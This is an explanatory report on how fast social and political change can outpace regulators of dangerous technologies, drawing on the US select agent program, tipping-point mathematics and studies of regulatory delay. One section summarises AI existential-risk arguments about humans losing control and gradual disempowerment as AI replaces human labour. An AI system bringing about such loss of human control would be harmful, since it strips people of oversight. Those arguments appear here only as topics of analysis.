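# How Rapid Social and Political Disruption Weakens the Institutions That Regulate Dangerous Technologies

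## What keeps dangerous technologies under control

Nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm too great to repair, so governments and professions decide in advance who may make, hold or use them. They do this through licensing agencies, criminal laws, arms treaties, military chains of command and the working habits of scientists and engineers. Each of these is an *institution*, meaning a lasting set of rules, roles and shared expectations, together with any organisation that carries them out. An institution that limits how people make, hold or use a dangerous technology is a *regulator*, whether or not it is a formal organisation. Regulators in this sense include the safety customs of a university biology department and the army unit that guards a store of warheads.

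The institutions that regulate dangerous technologies developed in particular circumstances. One argument is that rapid change in who has power, what people value or how they make sense of events can leave regulators in circumstances that do not suit them, so that their control weakens while the danger remains the same. Judging this argument requires knowing what that control consists of, and a laboratory that handles pathogens is small enough to examine part by part.

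### A laboratory and what it relies on

An American laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run. "Select agents" are the pathogens and toxins on a government list of severe threats to people, animals or plants. The laboratory submits a description of its rooms, its agents, its planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors check the site before the program issues a certificate and return later, sometimes unannounced. The FBI runs a records check on each person, which is valid for three years. The laboratory needs permission before it ships a sample to another laboratory. If it seriously breaks the rules, it can lose its registration or face a fine, and the program can refer possible crimes to the FBI. According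 to the program's annual report for 2024, inspectors made 196 visits that year, and the program covered 230 organisations and 8,902 people at the end of it.

All of that is in the regulations. It works only as long as several other things hold, and the regulations cannot supply them.

Regulation depends on a legislature that passes a budget to pay inspectors and on courts that uphold penalties. In 2024 the program suspended or revoked no registrations and referred one organisation for a possible fine, so much of the deterrent must have come from what laboratory directors expected to happen if they broke the rules. Those expectations hardly show up in the statistics, so they could weaken for some time before anyone noticed.

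Staff also have to report their own accidents. The program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, and 190 of them came from places not registered with it, such as diagnostic laboratories where someone may have opened a sample on the bench before anybody knew what it contained. The reports led to medical follow-up for 945 people, and none of the releases made anyone ill. Two government hotlines for confidential tips have received no more than five a year since 2015, so officials mostly learn about accidents from the people involved.

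These controls also depend on the public tolerating both nearby laboratories and the officials who decide which research is too risky. People have little reason to trust a risk review if they never see its findings. In 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, recommended that the federal health department share key information from its risk reviews of pathogen research with the public.

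Finally, everyone involved needs to agree on what an accident is. The program defines a theft as taking material without authorisation, a loss as failing to account for it, and a release as an exposure at work or an escape past the primary containment barriers, so a needlestick that infects nobody counts as a release. Eight of the nine losses in 2024 were due to record-keeping. Officials also revise what laboratories must report. A rule proposed in the Federal Register (2024), for example, would add a duty to report discoveries of select agents. In an early report to Congress, HHS and USDA, the two departments behind the program, counted 83 thefts, losses and releases between February 2003 and December 2006. There were 282 in 2024 alone, about thirteen times the earlier yearly rate. A good part of the rise probably reflects changes in who reports and what they think worth reporting, since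 laboratories are unlikely to have become thirteen times more careless. Countries agree even less with one another. GAO compared the guidance of ten members of the G20 group of large economies with ten key components of American laboratory safety and found that the match varied widely.

### Operating conditions and two senses of equilibrium

An institution's *operating conditions* are the political, social and technical circumstances in which it does its job. For a laboratory regulator, they include budgets, courts, candid staff, a tolerant public and shared definitions. These conditions are always changing slightly, and institutions adapt by changing their own rules and routines. In 2024, for example, the select agent program approved 960 amendments to laboratories' registrations, most of them new or altered work plans, and a revised list of agents took effect in January 2025. A *disruption*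 is a change in operating conditions that is fast compared with the time an institution needs to adjust. A regulator that rewrites its rules every five years can routinely handle a new laboratory technique that spreads over fifteen years, but the same technique would be a disruption if it arrived in a single summer.

People who worry about disruption often describe a working regulator as an *equilibrium*, a state that persists. A state might persist for two quite different reasons, and either can stop applying to the laboratory.

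One is that no one who matters gains by departing from it. Suppose a technician jabs a gloved finger with a contaminated needle while nobody is watching. Reporting costs her something, *c*: a form, an awkward conversation, weeks of temperature checks. Silence costs her the health risk of going untreated, *h*, plus the penalty for concealment, *F*, multiplied by the probability *p* that someone finds out. If she weighs only her own interest, she reports as long as

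*c* < *h* + *pF*.

A disruption can reverse this inequality even if the regulations stay the same. Having fewer inspectors lowers *p*, and courts that stop enforcing the rules lower *F*. A political campaign that turns every reported spill into a headline raises *c*. Her choice also depends on what other laboratories do. One more report attracts little notice when every laboratory is reporting, but if half of them stop, the honest ones look like the dangerous ones, and each laboratory that goes quiet makes it more tempting for the others to do the same.

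Controls on dangerous technologies also last because they recover from small disruptions. In the autumn of 2025, a lapse in federal funding limited the Federal Select Agent Program's staffing and operations for 43 days. For the previous three years, the program had sent every inspection report within its target of 30 business days. In 2025 it sent 88 percent on time, according to its summary for that year, and the lapse delayed 19 reports, which went out after 38 to 57 business days. The year's two urgent warnings still met their ten-day target, and officials expected a return to normal in 2026. The six-week lapse left a backlog, but a year-long one would probably also lead experienced inspectors to take other jobs, and their replacements would have to learn the work while the backlog grew. The program might then not return to its earlier performance.

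### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the case for worry runs as follows.

1. Regulators took their present form under past conditions, and they work well only within some range of conditions.
2. Disruption moves those conditions faster than regulators adjust, and in a direction that nobody chose for the sake of safety.
3. Most unplanned moves away from a working arrangement make it work worse.
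4. The hazard does not shrink to match. The pathogens are still in the freezer.
5. So a serious accident or misuse becomes more likely until the regulators catch up.

The first half of step 1 is close to a truism, but the width of the range is an empirical question whose answer differs between regulators. The funding lapse of 2025 suggests that the range can be wider than pessimists assume. Step 2 needs evidence about how fast the change happens and how fast the institution adjusts, since the ratio between these speeds determines how far the institution falls behind. Step 4 is nearly a matter of physics for anthrax spores or plutonium, although an upheaval could also shut down the dangerous work, and with AI the hazard itself is growing. Step 5 follows from the other steps but does not specify the size of the increase.

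The argument depends mostly on step 3, which its defenders tend to assert without evidence. In his 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* (Keep The Future Human), Anthony Aguirre writes that there are "vastly more ways to make complex systems worse than better" and compares disruption to taking a sledgehammer to a factory. He offers no data for the general claim.

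A simple geometric model shows when he would be right. In the model, each condition that matters to a laboratory's safety is a separate dimension, there is one best point, and safety falls off evenly with distance from it. The laboratory is at a distance *z* from that point. A very small random move brings it closer about half the time. The odds get worse as the move gets longer, especially when many conditions matter, and a move longer than 2*z* always leaves the laboratory farther away. Step 3 is therefore strong for large disruptions and for regulators that were already close to their best, but weak for small disruptions and for regulators that were poor to begin with. It also assumes that the move is random, which a deliberate reform is not.

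### Where the argument comes from

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term *cultural lag* for the delay between a change in material conditions, such as machines or natural resources, and the change in the laws, customs and beliefs through which people cope with them. His main test case was industrial accidents. Powered machinery made factory work dangerous, and Germany had a compensation scheme for injured workers by 1884, but injured Americans kept suing their employers for another generation, in cases that often lasted years. He also estimated that American forest conservation lagged by a quarter of a century or more. The profile *William Fielding Ogburn* describes the lag as "a period of disequilibrium", which is close to the wording of the steps above.

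Ogburn recognized that it is hard to show that a law fitted its circumstances at one date but not at another, and he admitted that the verdict is often a matter of opinion. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of his concept, attributes its long life partly to the fact that it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial, and notes that it revived briefly when atomic power arrived. Anyone who now calls a regulator outdated faces the same charge, so they need a measure of fit that does not simply restate their politics. The argument here also differs from Ogburn's about what changes first. He thought that in modern times the initial change was usually material, whereas here it can be a coup, an election or a collapse of trust, while the technology stays the same.

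*Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), an AI Impacts wiki page by Katja Grace with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, presents a more recent, related argument about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a drastic and lasting loss of human control over the future. It argues that advanced AI will probably have a large impact compared with other developments and is therefore more likely to affect humanity's long-term course. Since developments with larger impacts are more worth influencing, other things equal, and AI currently looks possible to influence, it concludes that AI is especially worth trying to influence. The argument does not, however, establish that the impact will be bad.

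AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes a shorter version that does address danger. It argues that AI will have very large impacts relative to human society, and that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. Neither page mentions equilibrium or disruption. The shorter version doesn't explain how large impacts create large risks, and the weakening of regulators is one possible explanation.

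The counterarguments on the two pages are worth having, because several carry over. The longer page has six:

- The argument is a rule of thumb, and nobody knows how true it is.
- It is unclear what counts as one development, since lumping more things together makes any development bigger.
- It is unclear what world the comparison assumes, whether one with no AI or one that stays as it is.
- Scale helps to dismiss trivial causes but does little to rank two vast ones, and the example given is "working on functional institutions" against working on AI.
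- How easily people can influence a development matters as much as the stakes, and calls for numbers.
- Some valuable actions are not responses to any development at all.

AI Impacts objects that "large impact" in the two-step version of the disruption argument is too vague to test, since continued electricity production has enormous effects and nobody calls electricity producers an existential risk for that reason. It adds that tiny acts can also have huge consequences, so the same reasoning would imply that nobody should leave the house. Both objections apply to any version of the argument that relies on size alone, but they are weaker against one that identifies which condition changed and which regulator depended on it.

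The same list includes an argument closer to the numbered steps, under the heading of loss of control via speed. In this argument, faster change leaves people less time to make considered choices, until their choices hardly count. AI Impacts gives two replies. AI may not bring very rapid change, and it may speed up the processes through which people take part in decisions, which would mean that adaptation can accelerate too.

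Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how local disruptions from AI could accumulate and make institutions less resilient, until a modest shock sets off a cascade of failures. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to run them, and that AI weakens this dependence as it replaces human labour and thought. In both papers the damage can build gradually, so sudden change is only one way institutions might fail.

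### Stable but unsafe

An equilibrium can be stable in either sense and still be unsafe, because bad arrangements can last too.

In July 2014, CDC stopped shipping high-hazard biological materials, but only after incidents with anthrax and bird flu that may have exposed its own laboratory workers. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported that GAO had already found the United States lacked national standards for designing, building and operating high-containment laboratories. Those standards were still missing when the incidents occurred.

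This objection applies to step 3, which is about a *working* arrangement. Defenders of the argument have to show from a regulator's record that it works, because its long survival isn't enough evidence. The select agent program has a good record. Since it began in 2003, work with select agents in the laboratories it regulates has killed no laboratory workers and is not reported to have made anyone in the general public ill. But clean records are hard to interpret when disasters are rare. Even if the chance of a public outbreak were as high as one in eight every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of going 22 years without one.

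The objection does not make disruption a remedy either. In the geometrical picture, an unsafe regulator has a large *z*, and a random move improves it almost half the time but never more than half. An unplanned shock is likely to make a good regulator worse. The odds could be better if there are several quite different ways of being safe, since a big jump might land near one of them, or if reformers use the upheaval to tighten control, as they sometimes have. Defenders of the argument therefore need to show, for each regulator, that it was containing the hazard tolerably well before the shock and that the shock removed something the containment depended on.

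## How an institution falls behind when conditions change quickly

Step 2 of the argument compares how fast conditions change with how fast a regulator adjusts. Mathematicians who study the climate and ecosystems have studied this comparison and shown that a system can collapse under a change it would have survived at a slower pace. Their results need some adapting before they apply to a laboratory inspectorate or a weapons command, but the central one can be stated in a few short equations.

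### Three ways to tip

Someone can get a marble out of a bowl by flicking it hard enough to clear the rim, by slowly flattening the bowl until no hollow is left to hold it, or by jerking the bowl sideways so that the marble lags behind and rolls out over the trailing edge. In the last case the bowl keeps its shape, and the marble would have stayed inside if the person had slid the bowl gently to the same spot.

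*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) proposed separate names for three ways a system can tip. Noise-induced tipping comes from a large enough shock. Bifurcation-induced tipping happens when outside stress reaches a level at which the stable state disappears. *Rate-induced tipping* happens when conditions change too fast for a system to follow, although it could have survived the same change made slowly. A laboratory regulator could suffer any of them. A year without funding might scatter its inspectors permanently. A shrinking budget might reach a level at which the remaining staff cannot cover the laboratories, however they are arranged. Laboratories might adopt new methods so quickly that the rules always describe the previous generation of equipment, even though a workable set of rules exists for each generation.

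Rate-induced tipping is the least intuitive of these, because a safe state is available the whole time. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2023), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, distinguish a critical level, which is dangerous however slowly conditions approach it, from a critical rate of change, which can exist even where no level is dangerous. Certain nerve cells, for example, tolerate a slow rise in voltage up to very high levels but fire if it rises fast enough. Wieczorek and colleagues also distinguish irreversible cases from reversible ones, in which the system moves far from its original state and then returns to it. Reversibility is less reassuring with pathogens or warheads, since a regulator that fails for two years and then recovers has still left the hazard uncontrolled for that time.

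Two mathematical results limit how much institutional failure can be blamed on the speed of change. Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2016), in *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension*, proved that if a stable state persists without a break from the old conditions to the new ones, the system will follow it as long as the change is slow enough. They also found a condition under which no speed is dangerous for systems with a single variable: at every stage, the system would still recover from any of the stable states it has passed through. For a regulator, this suggests asking whether the agency as it was ten years ago would return to working order if it were placed in today's conditions and those conditions stopped changing. If it would, and so would every other earlier version, then speed alone probably can't make the agency fail. Rate-induced tipping is a worry only when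 the total change is large enough that an earlier version of the institution could not recover under current conditions.

Whether an institution falls behind also depends on how far a given change moves the target. In the simplest calculation by Ashwin and colleagues, a system trails its stable state by a distance equal to the speed at which that state moves divided by the system's recovery rate. The system tips if this distance exceeds a fixed radius. Even a slow outside change can move the stable state a long way. For instance, once researchers can build a virus from its published genetic sequence, locks on the freezers that hold natural samples protect much less, so a single technical advance may call for a very different regulator.

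### The model term by term

*Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues, 2023) presents a model meant to cover coral reefs, cities, financial markets and political systems. The model represents outside conditions as a single number, *E*, which changes at a steady rate *r*. The system has no influence on *E*, which is a simplification for regulators, since their job is partly to influence the technology around them.

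A second number, *e*, stands for the conditions that the institution is currently suited to. The difference *E* − *e* is its *adaptation lag*. The institution closes the lag according to

d*e*/d*t* = *a*(*E* − *e*),

where the left side means the speed at which *e* changes and *a* is the *adaptation rate*, the fraction of the gap that the institution closes in a given time. With *a* = 0.2 a year, a gap would halve in about three and a half years if conditions stood still. The equation also makes the institution adapt faster when it fits worse.

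The third number, *x*, is the institution's health, which follows

d*x*/d*t* = −*x*² + 1 − (*E* − *e*)².

Suppose first that the lag is zero. Health then stops changing at *x* = 1, where −*x*² and +1 cancel. If health drops to 0.5, the right side becomes positive and health climbs back to 1. The terms also cancel at *x* = −1, but health recovers if it is slightly above this point and falls forever if it is slightly below. The −*x*² term comes from the simplest standard equation that has both a healthy state and a point of no return, not from anything about agencies or treaties.

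The last term represents the harm from being out of date. Because the lag is squared, small lags do little harm. A lag of 0.1 subtracts 0.01, and a lag of 0.5 subtracts 0.25. For any fixed lag below 1, the healthy state is at the square root of 1 − (*E* − *e*)² and the point of no return is at minus that value. The two approach each other as the lag grows, meet when it reaches 1, and disappear beyond that. One unit of *E* is therefore the largest lag the institution can survive indefinitely, and anyone applying the model to a real regulator would first have to measure that unit.

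The lag itself follows from the first two ingredients. Conditions widen it at rate *r*, and adaptation narrows it at *a* times its current size:

d(*E* − *e*)/d*t* = *r* − *a*(*E* − *e*).

An institution that starts with a perfect fit falls behind at first, because it has no gap to respond to. As the gap grows, adaptation speeds up until it matches the outside change, and the lag settles at *r*/*a*. Putting that into the health equation gives a steady healthy state of

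*x* = √(1 − (*r*/*a*)²),

which exists only if *r* is less than *a*. So for change that continues indefinitely, the critical rate is *r* = *a*. It makes no difference how far conditions eventually go. An institution that can keep up with the pace can follow them any distance, with a constant lag.

Most of the damage occurs as the rate of change nears the critical rate. At half the critical rate, health is 0.87, and the distance down to the point of no return is 1.73, compared with 2 in calm conditions. At nine-tenths of the critical rate, health is 0.44 and the distance is only 0.87. A shock that the institution would have survived in calm conditions can now push it past the point of no return. Slyman and Jones (2022), in *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert*, studied the combination of changing conditions and random disturbances in a related model. They found that the disturbances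 could cause tipping well below the critical rate, with a much higher probability than they would have on their own. Keeping *r* below *a* therefore does not guarantee that a regulator is safe.

The usual warning signs that a system is nearing its limit are slower recovery from small disturbances and larger fluctuations. *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) shows that these signs can fail when the danger comes from the speed of change, because the system may stay locally stable while it loses track of its moving target. In the model of Vasconcelos and colleagues, recovery does slow down as the lag widens, so a regulator that takes longer to clear its backlog after each interruption may be falling further behind. This would be weak evidence about a real agency, where a slow recovery has many possible causes.

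### The same change at two speeds

An institution with *a* = 0.2 per year might face a total change of 6 units, which is six times the lag it can bear.

If the change is spread over 60 years, its rate is *r* = 0.1. The lag rises towards *r*/*a* = 0.5 without reaching it, and health falls only to about 0.87. When the change ends, the lag fades and health returns to 1. The institution survives a change that would have destroyed it if it had happened overnight.

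If the same change happens in only 20 years, *r* = 0.3 and the lag rises toward 1.5. It passes 1 after about five and a half years, when a little over a quarter of the change has happened, and from then on no healthy state exists. Health is still about 0.43 at that point because it takes time to fall. It drops below zero in the eighth year and below −1 near the end of the ninth, when conditions have changed by about 2.6 of the eventual 6 units. Even if *E* stopped changing then, the institution would not recover in the model.

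Spreading the 6 units over 30 years gives *r* = 0.2, the dividing line for sustained change. A healthy institution would survive a total change of less than 1 unit even if it happened instantly. Whether an upheaval is "too fast" therefore depends partly on its size.

### Why a brief overshoot can be survived

In the fast scenario, more than three years pass between the loss of the healthy state and the point of no return, and the institution can still recover if conditions stop changing during that time. Suppose *E* stops changing after seven years, at 2.1 units, when the lag has reached 1.13. Adaptation then shrinks the lag, which falls back below 1 about seven months later. Health falls almost to zero and then climbs back towards 1.

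If conditions stop changing a year later, at 2.4 units, the institution's health does not recover. The lag peaks at 1.20 and drops below 1 within eleven months, but by then health has already fallen too far. Health falls past −1 about six months after the lag returns to a level that a healthy institution could bear.

According to *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023), a system can safely exceed a threshold if it spends little time beyond it compared with the system's own timescale. In *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, Ritchie (2017) derived that, for slow changes, four times the excess halves the time the system can safely spend beyond the threshold. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) reports that this rule holds for shallow overshoots, but that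 the safe time shrinks faster for deep ones, so four times the excess may leave closer to a quarter of the time.

The select agent program's funding lapse in 2025 fits this picture but does not prove it. The worked example assumes a much faster decline than many institutions would experience. Its equation for institutional health has no rate constant of its own, so when time is measured in years, a small disturbance to a healthy institution halves in about four months. A treaty body whose working habits decay over decades would take longer to collapse under the same lag and could outlast a longer crisis.

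### When change accelerates

Vasconcelos and colleagues model change at a constant speed, but the change caused by an arms race or a new technology may accelerate. This report extends their model to accelerating change. It keeps their adaptation equation with a fixed *a* and lets conditions grow exponentially, as exp(*gt*), where *g* is the growth rate.

After an initial adjustment, *e* grows at the same percentage rate as *E* but stays a fixed fraction of it. Writing *e* = *cE* and substituting gives *gc* = *a*(1 − *c*), so *c* = *a*/(*g* + *a*), and the lag is

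*E* − *e* = *g*/(*g* + *a*) × *E*.

The lag is a constant share of a quantity that grows without limit, so the lag also grows without limit. If an institution's adaptation rate is fixed, its lag eventually exceeds 1, however high that rate is.

Suppose conditions, *E*, grow at a rate of *g* = 0.1 a year, doubling about every seven years, and the institution's adaptation rate is *a* = 0.2. The lag then approaches a third of *E*. If *E* starts at 1 and the institution fits it perfectly, the lag passes 1 after about 11 years. Doubling the adaptation rate to 0.4, which would be a very ambitious reform for most agencies, delays that to about 16 years. Each further doubling of *a* adds at most about seven years, the time conditions take to double.

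The result changes if the adaptation rate rises as well. Suppose that *a* is always *k* times the current speed of change, *r*. The lag then obeys

d(*E* − *e*)/d*t* = *r*(1 − *k*(*E* − *e*)),

and settles at 1/*k* no matter how fast *r* grows. Any *k* above 1 keeps it below the limit. But *a* has to keep growing at the same percentage rate as *r*. If it grows more slowly, the lag still rises without limit, only later. People who expect institutions to cope with accelerating change are therefore committed to a demanding claim, that adaptation will accelerate about as much as the change does. Such a claim could be true, particularly if the technology that speeds up the change also speeds up rule-making.

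A growing lag does not have to end in collapse. *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping* (Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau, 2021) solves the same tracking equation with the adaptation rate set to 1 and also finds a gap that grows without bound. It argues that this should not be called tipping, because the system keeps following a single smooth path and never jumps to a different kind of behaviour. A lag can cause collapse only if lags above a fixed size harm the system, as they do in the health equation.

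Whether a fixed size is realistic depends on the hazard. An inspectorate that always reaches two-thirds of the laboratories it should will miss 10 when there are 30 and 1,000 when there are 3,000. If the share missed is what matters, its performance has not changed. It then makes sense to measure conditions by the logarithm of the number of laboratories, which rises steadily when the number grows exponentially, so a fixed adaptation rate can be enough. But if one escaped pathogen could start an epidemic, 1,000 uninspected laboratories are far more dangerous than 10. The pessimistic result is therefore most convincing for hazards where a single failure is catastrophic and the number of places where it could happen is growing.

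### Populations that chase a moving optimum

In the 1990s, biologists reached a similar conclusion about evolution. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande, and later Reinhard Bürger and Lynch, modelled what happens to a population when the best value of some trait, such as body size, keeps shifting as the environment changes. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews their models. At first the population barely responds and falls behind. The further behind it falls, the more strongly selection favours individuals closer to the new optimum, until the trait evolves as fast as the optimum moves and the lag becomes constant. The harm from that lag is approximately proportional to the square of the optimum's speed, as in the institutional model. If the optimum moves faster than a critical rate, individuals leave too few offspring to replace themselves, and the population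 dies out.

Extinction then usually comes quickly, because a shrinking population loses the genetic variation it needs to adapt. The basic institutional model leaves out the corresponding feedback, in which an institution's poor health slows its adaptation.

Kopp and Matuszewski found that very strong selection is harmful in itself, but that weak selection is also dangerous when the optimum keeps moving, because it lets the population fall far behind before it adapts. Something similar could happen to a regulator whose small failures have no consequences for anyone.

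The traditional estimate of the maximum sustainable rate of change is about a tenth of a standard deviation of the trait per generation, although Bürger and Lynch thought it could be as low as a hundredth. In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) simulated 120,000 populations with characteristics drawn from studies of wild species. Only about 5 percent survived 240,000 generations of steady change. The survivors had typically adapted at 3 percent of a standard deviation per generation, or about 2 percent after a correction for their unusually high mutation rates, and Pagel and colleagues suggest 2 to 4 percent as a yardstick. They also warn that a population changing at a steady pace can appear to keep up while falling further and further behind. Counting an agency's revisions can mislead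 in the same way. The select agent program approved 960 amendments in 2024, which shows that it was changing but not whether it was changing fast enough.

The resemblance between the two kinds of model lends some support to the idea that anything that corrects itself in proportion to its error will lag behind a moving target, which follows from arithmetic. Institutions still differ from species, because a legislature can pass a law before the conditions it addresses arrive, while natural selection acts only on present conditions.

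### Nobody has measured the lag of a regulator

Biologists can at least test whether a population is falling too far behind a changing environment. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* applies the model of Bürger and Lynch to wild animals by comparing how far a population lags behind its optimum with the critical lag at which it only just replaces itself. But poorly chosen measurements can make the results misleading. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a study of Dutch great tits, which need to lay their eggs in time for the caterpillar season. One model indicated that even mild warming would bring the birds close to the maximum rate of change they could sustain. Another, which looked better suited to the species, implied that faster warming would help them survive. The researchers blamed the temperature measure, which was a poor proxy for whatever determines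 the best laying date.

No one has fitted the model of Vasconcelos and colleagues to any regulator. "Health" could mean the share of inspections completed, the honesty of accident reports or the number of accidents avoided, and "conditions" could mean budgets, public trust or the number of laboratories. Neither has agreed units, so nobody can tell whether conditions are changing at half a particular agency's critical rate or well above it, or use the model to show that any actual upheaval was too fast. Vasconcelos and colleagues concede that data on abrupt transitions are often missing or come from only a few cases, and that general statistical methods for estimating such models are lacking. They nevertheless write that AI development outpaces regulatory institutions by "many orders of magnitude", without measuring either speed.

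The model also cannot show that institutions collapse abruptly when they fall behind, because it assumes they do. If −*x*² in the health equation is replaced with −*x*, the steady state becomes 1 − (*r*/*a*)². Health then declines smoothly as change speeds up and recovers whenever the lag closes. The steady lag of *r*/*a* is the same in both versions, so it is the more robust result. Choosing between the two versions would require evidence about how actual regulators have failed.

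The adaptation rate is probably the easiest of the missing quantities to estimate, since governments put dates on their rules. If an agency takes seven years to close half of a known gap between its rules and current practice, and practice doesn't change during that time, *a* is about 0.1 per year.

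## Why regulators adjust slowly and what can speed them up

The time that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) takes to issue standards gives a rough measure of how quickly one American regulator adapts. OSHA sets rules to protect workers from toxic chemicals, explosives, infected blood and other hazards. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) tracked the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public notice to the final rule, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. A standard on blood-borne pathogens took about four years, and one on chemicals in laboratories took almost nine. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reported that OSHA takes about 50 percent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards.

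In the model of Vasconcelos and colleagues, an institution trails steady change by 1/*a* years, so a delay of 93 months corresponds to an *a* of about 0.13 per year. The true value of *a* is probably lower, because GAO started counting when OSHA announced that it was working on a hazard, which may be long after the hazard appeared. GAO also timed only the standards that OSHA finished, and by 2012 OSHA had spent 15 years on a silica dust standard without completing it.

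### Timetables and vetoes

Procedures and schedules cause part of the delay. Before OSHA can propose a standard, it has to show that meeting it is technically and financially feasible for employers in every affected industry. Its staff usually visit workplaces by invitation, and an industry-wide survey takes at least a year to design and get approved. Consulting small businesses adds about eight months. The final rule comes an average of 39 months after the proposal, following public comments and hearings. The agency's politically appointed head typically stays for about three years, so work on a standard spans two or three heads on average, and new heads tend to change the priorities. Treaties also have set schedules; the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, hold a review conference every five years. Most of these steps take as long for a grave hazard as for a minor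 one, whereas in the model an institution adapts faster the worse it fits.

Reaching agreement also takes time. The political scientist George Tsebelis compares countries by their *veto players*, the people or bodies that must agree to a change in policy. A new law needs the agreement of one body in Greece and three in the United States (the House, the Senate and the president). Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when they want more different things. In a 1999 article, *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis tested this on legislative records and found that governments made up of more parties with wider ideological differences produced fewer significant laws.

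Disagreement can delay changes to a rule even when everyone works fast. Suppose two chambers must agree on how strict a rule should be. One always wants it two units laxer than the hazard warrants, and the other two units stricter. As long as the existing rule lies between those positions, any change would displease one chamber, so the rule stays the same. Both will prefer a tighter rule only when the hazard has grown more than two units beyond it. If they then adjust in small steps, the rule follows the hazard but stays about two units behind. Hiring more staff or shortening the consultation would not close that gap, and the gap would widen if the chambers moved further apart. *Measuring the Stasis*, a study of the American budget and public laws, links growing polarisation in Congress to longer periods without change and fewer big shifts.

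### Attention and sunk expertise

A regulator can work on only a few problems at once. OSHA usually assigns about five people to a new standard. In the late 1990s it assigned nearly 50 full-time staff, half its economists and seven or eight lawyers to an ergonomics standard meant to prevent injuries from lifting and repetitive work. Several other standards lost priority while OSHA took this one from proposal to final rule in a single year, and Congress then cancelled the ergonomics standard.

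People who have mastered a rule have a reason to keep it. Inspectors know what to look for, companies have bought equipment that complies, and lawyers know how the courts interpret each clause. A new rule makes some of that knowledge and equipment useless. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, speculate that companies often prefer a poor but stable rule to a changing one that upsets their business plans. Some officials told them that re-examining old rules was a luxury when the budget barely covered new ones. A settled rule also discourages research that might show it to be wrong, because few funders will pay to study a question an agency has closed.

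### Long stillness and sudden jumps

Because attention is limited and agreement takes effort, politicians should tend to correct rules infrequently and in large steps. Suppose a rule falls one unit further behind each year, and politicians act only when the gap reaches *C* units, the point at which a correction justifies the trouble. They will then make a correction of *C* units every *C* years. If greater trouble doubles that threshold, corrections become half as frequent and twice as large. The widest gap also doubles, and for a catastrophic hazard it may matter more than the average gap. The time needed to write a new rule widens the gap further. If conditions change at a rate of *r* units a year and writing the rule takes *T* years, the gap reaches *C* + *rT* by the time the rule takes effect, so a slow procedure does more harm when conditions change faster.

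In *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) looked for this pattern in 305,486 observations of elections, share prices, newspaper coverage, congressional hearings, laws, presidential orders and federal spending. They compare policy to an earthquake zone, where friction holds the plates still while pressure builds. They open with the example of Social Security, the American public pension. Congress made only two very minor adjustments to it between 1939 and 1950, although two presidents pressed for reform, and then raised benefits by 77 percent in one law.

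If governments responded in proportion to many independent signals, their yearly changes would roughly follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. The budget data contain far more tiny changes and far more extreme ones than that distribution would, and few moderate ones. Jones and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and rises as the tails get heavier. The values were about 4 to 6 for elections, 24 for laws and 85 for the spending that Congress authorises. The value for presidential orders, which need one person's signature, was only 10.

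The ranking broadly supports the idea that friction makes change more abrupt, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people copying one another could also produce heavy tails. There are exceptions, such as congressional hearings, which scored higher than laws even though a hearing is easier to arrange. But a few extreme values can greatly change the kurtosis, and the team's more detailed estimates do place laws above hearings. Those estimates also suggested that budget changes follow a power law, a distribution in which huge changes are rare but far from negligible. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) extended the finding to many Western democracies in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) later warned in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that the graphs researchers use to identify power laws can mislead,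 so the exact shape of the distribution is less certain than its heavy tails.

Elections do not seem to trigger the jumps. In *Explaining Punctuations*, Baumgartner and Epp (2013) studied 3,581 yearly changes in categories of American federal spending between 1947 and 2009 and counted the most extreme tenth as jumps. Jumps made up 10.1 percent of the changes in new presidents' first budgets and 10.0 percent of those in later budgets. Disaster relief had 26 jumps, while consumer and occupational health and safety had none. Spending is only a rough proxy for the quality of regulation, but the lack of jumps in health and safety is a reason to doubt that every neglected regulator eventually gets a large correction.

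### Drift, foresight and the pacing problem

When circumstances change, a rule that stays the same can have a different effect or none at all. This is called *policy drift*. The political scientist Jacob Hacker developed the idea in his work on American social policy, and Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen included it among their types of gradual institutional change. Drift helps people who want weaker regulation, because they only have to block updates rather than win a vote for repeal.

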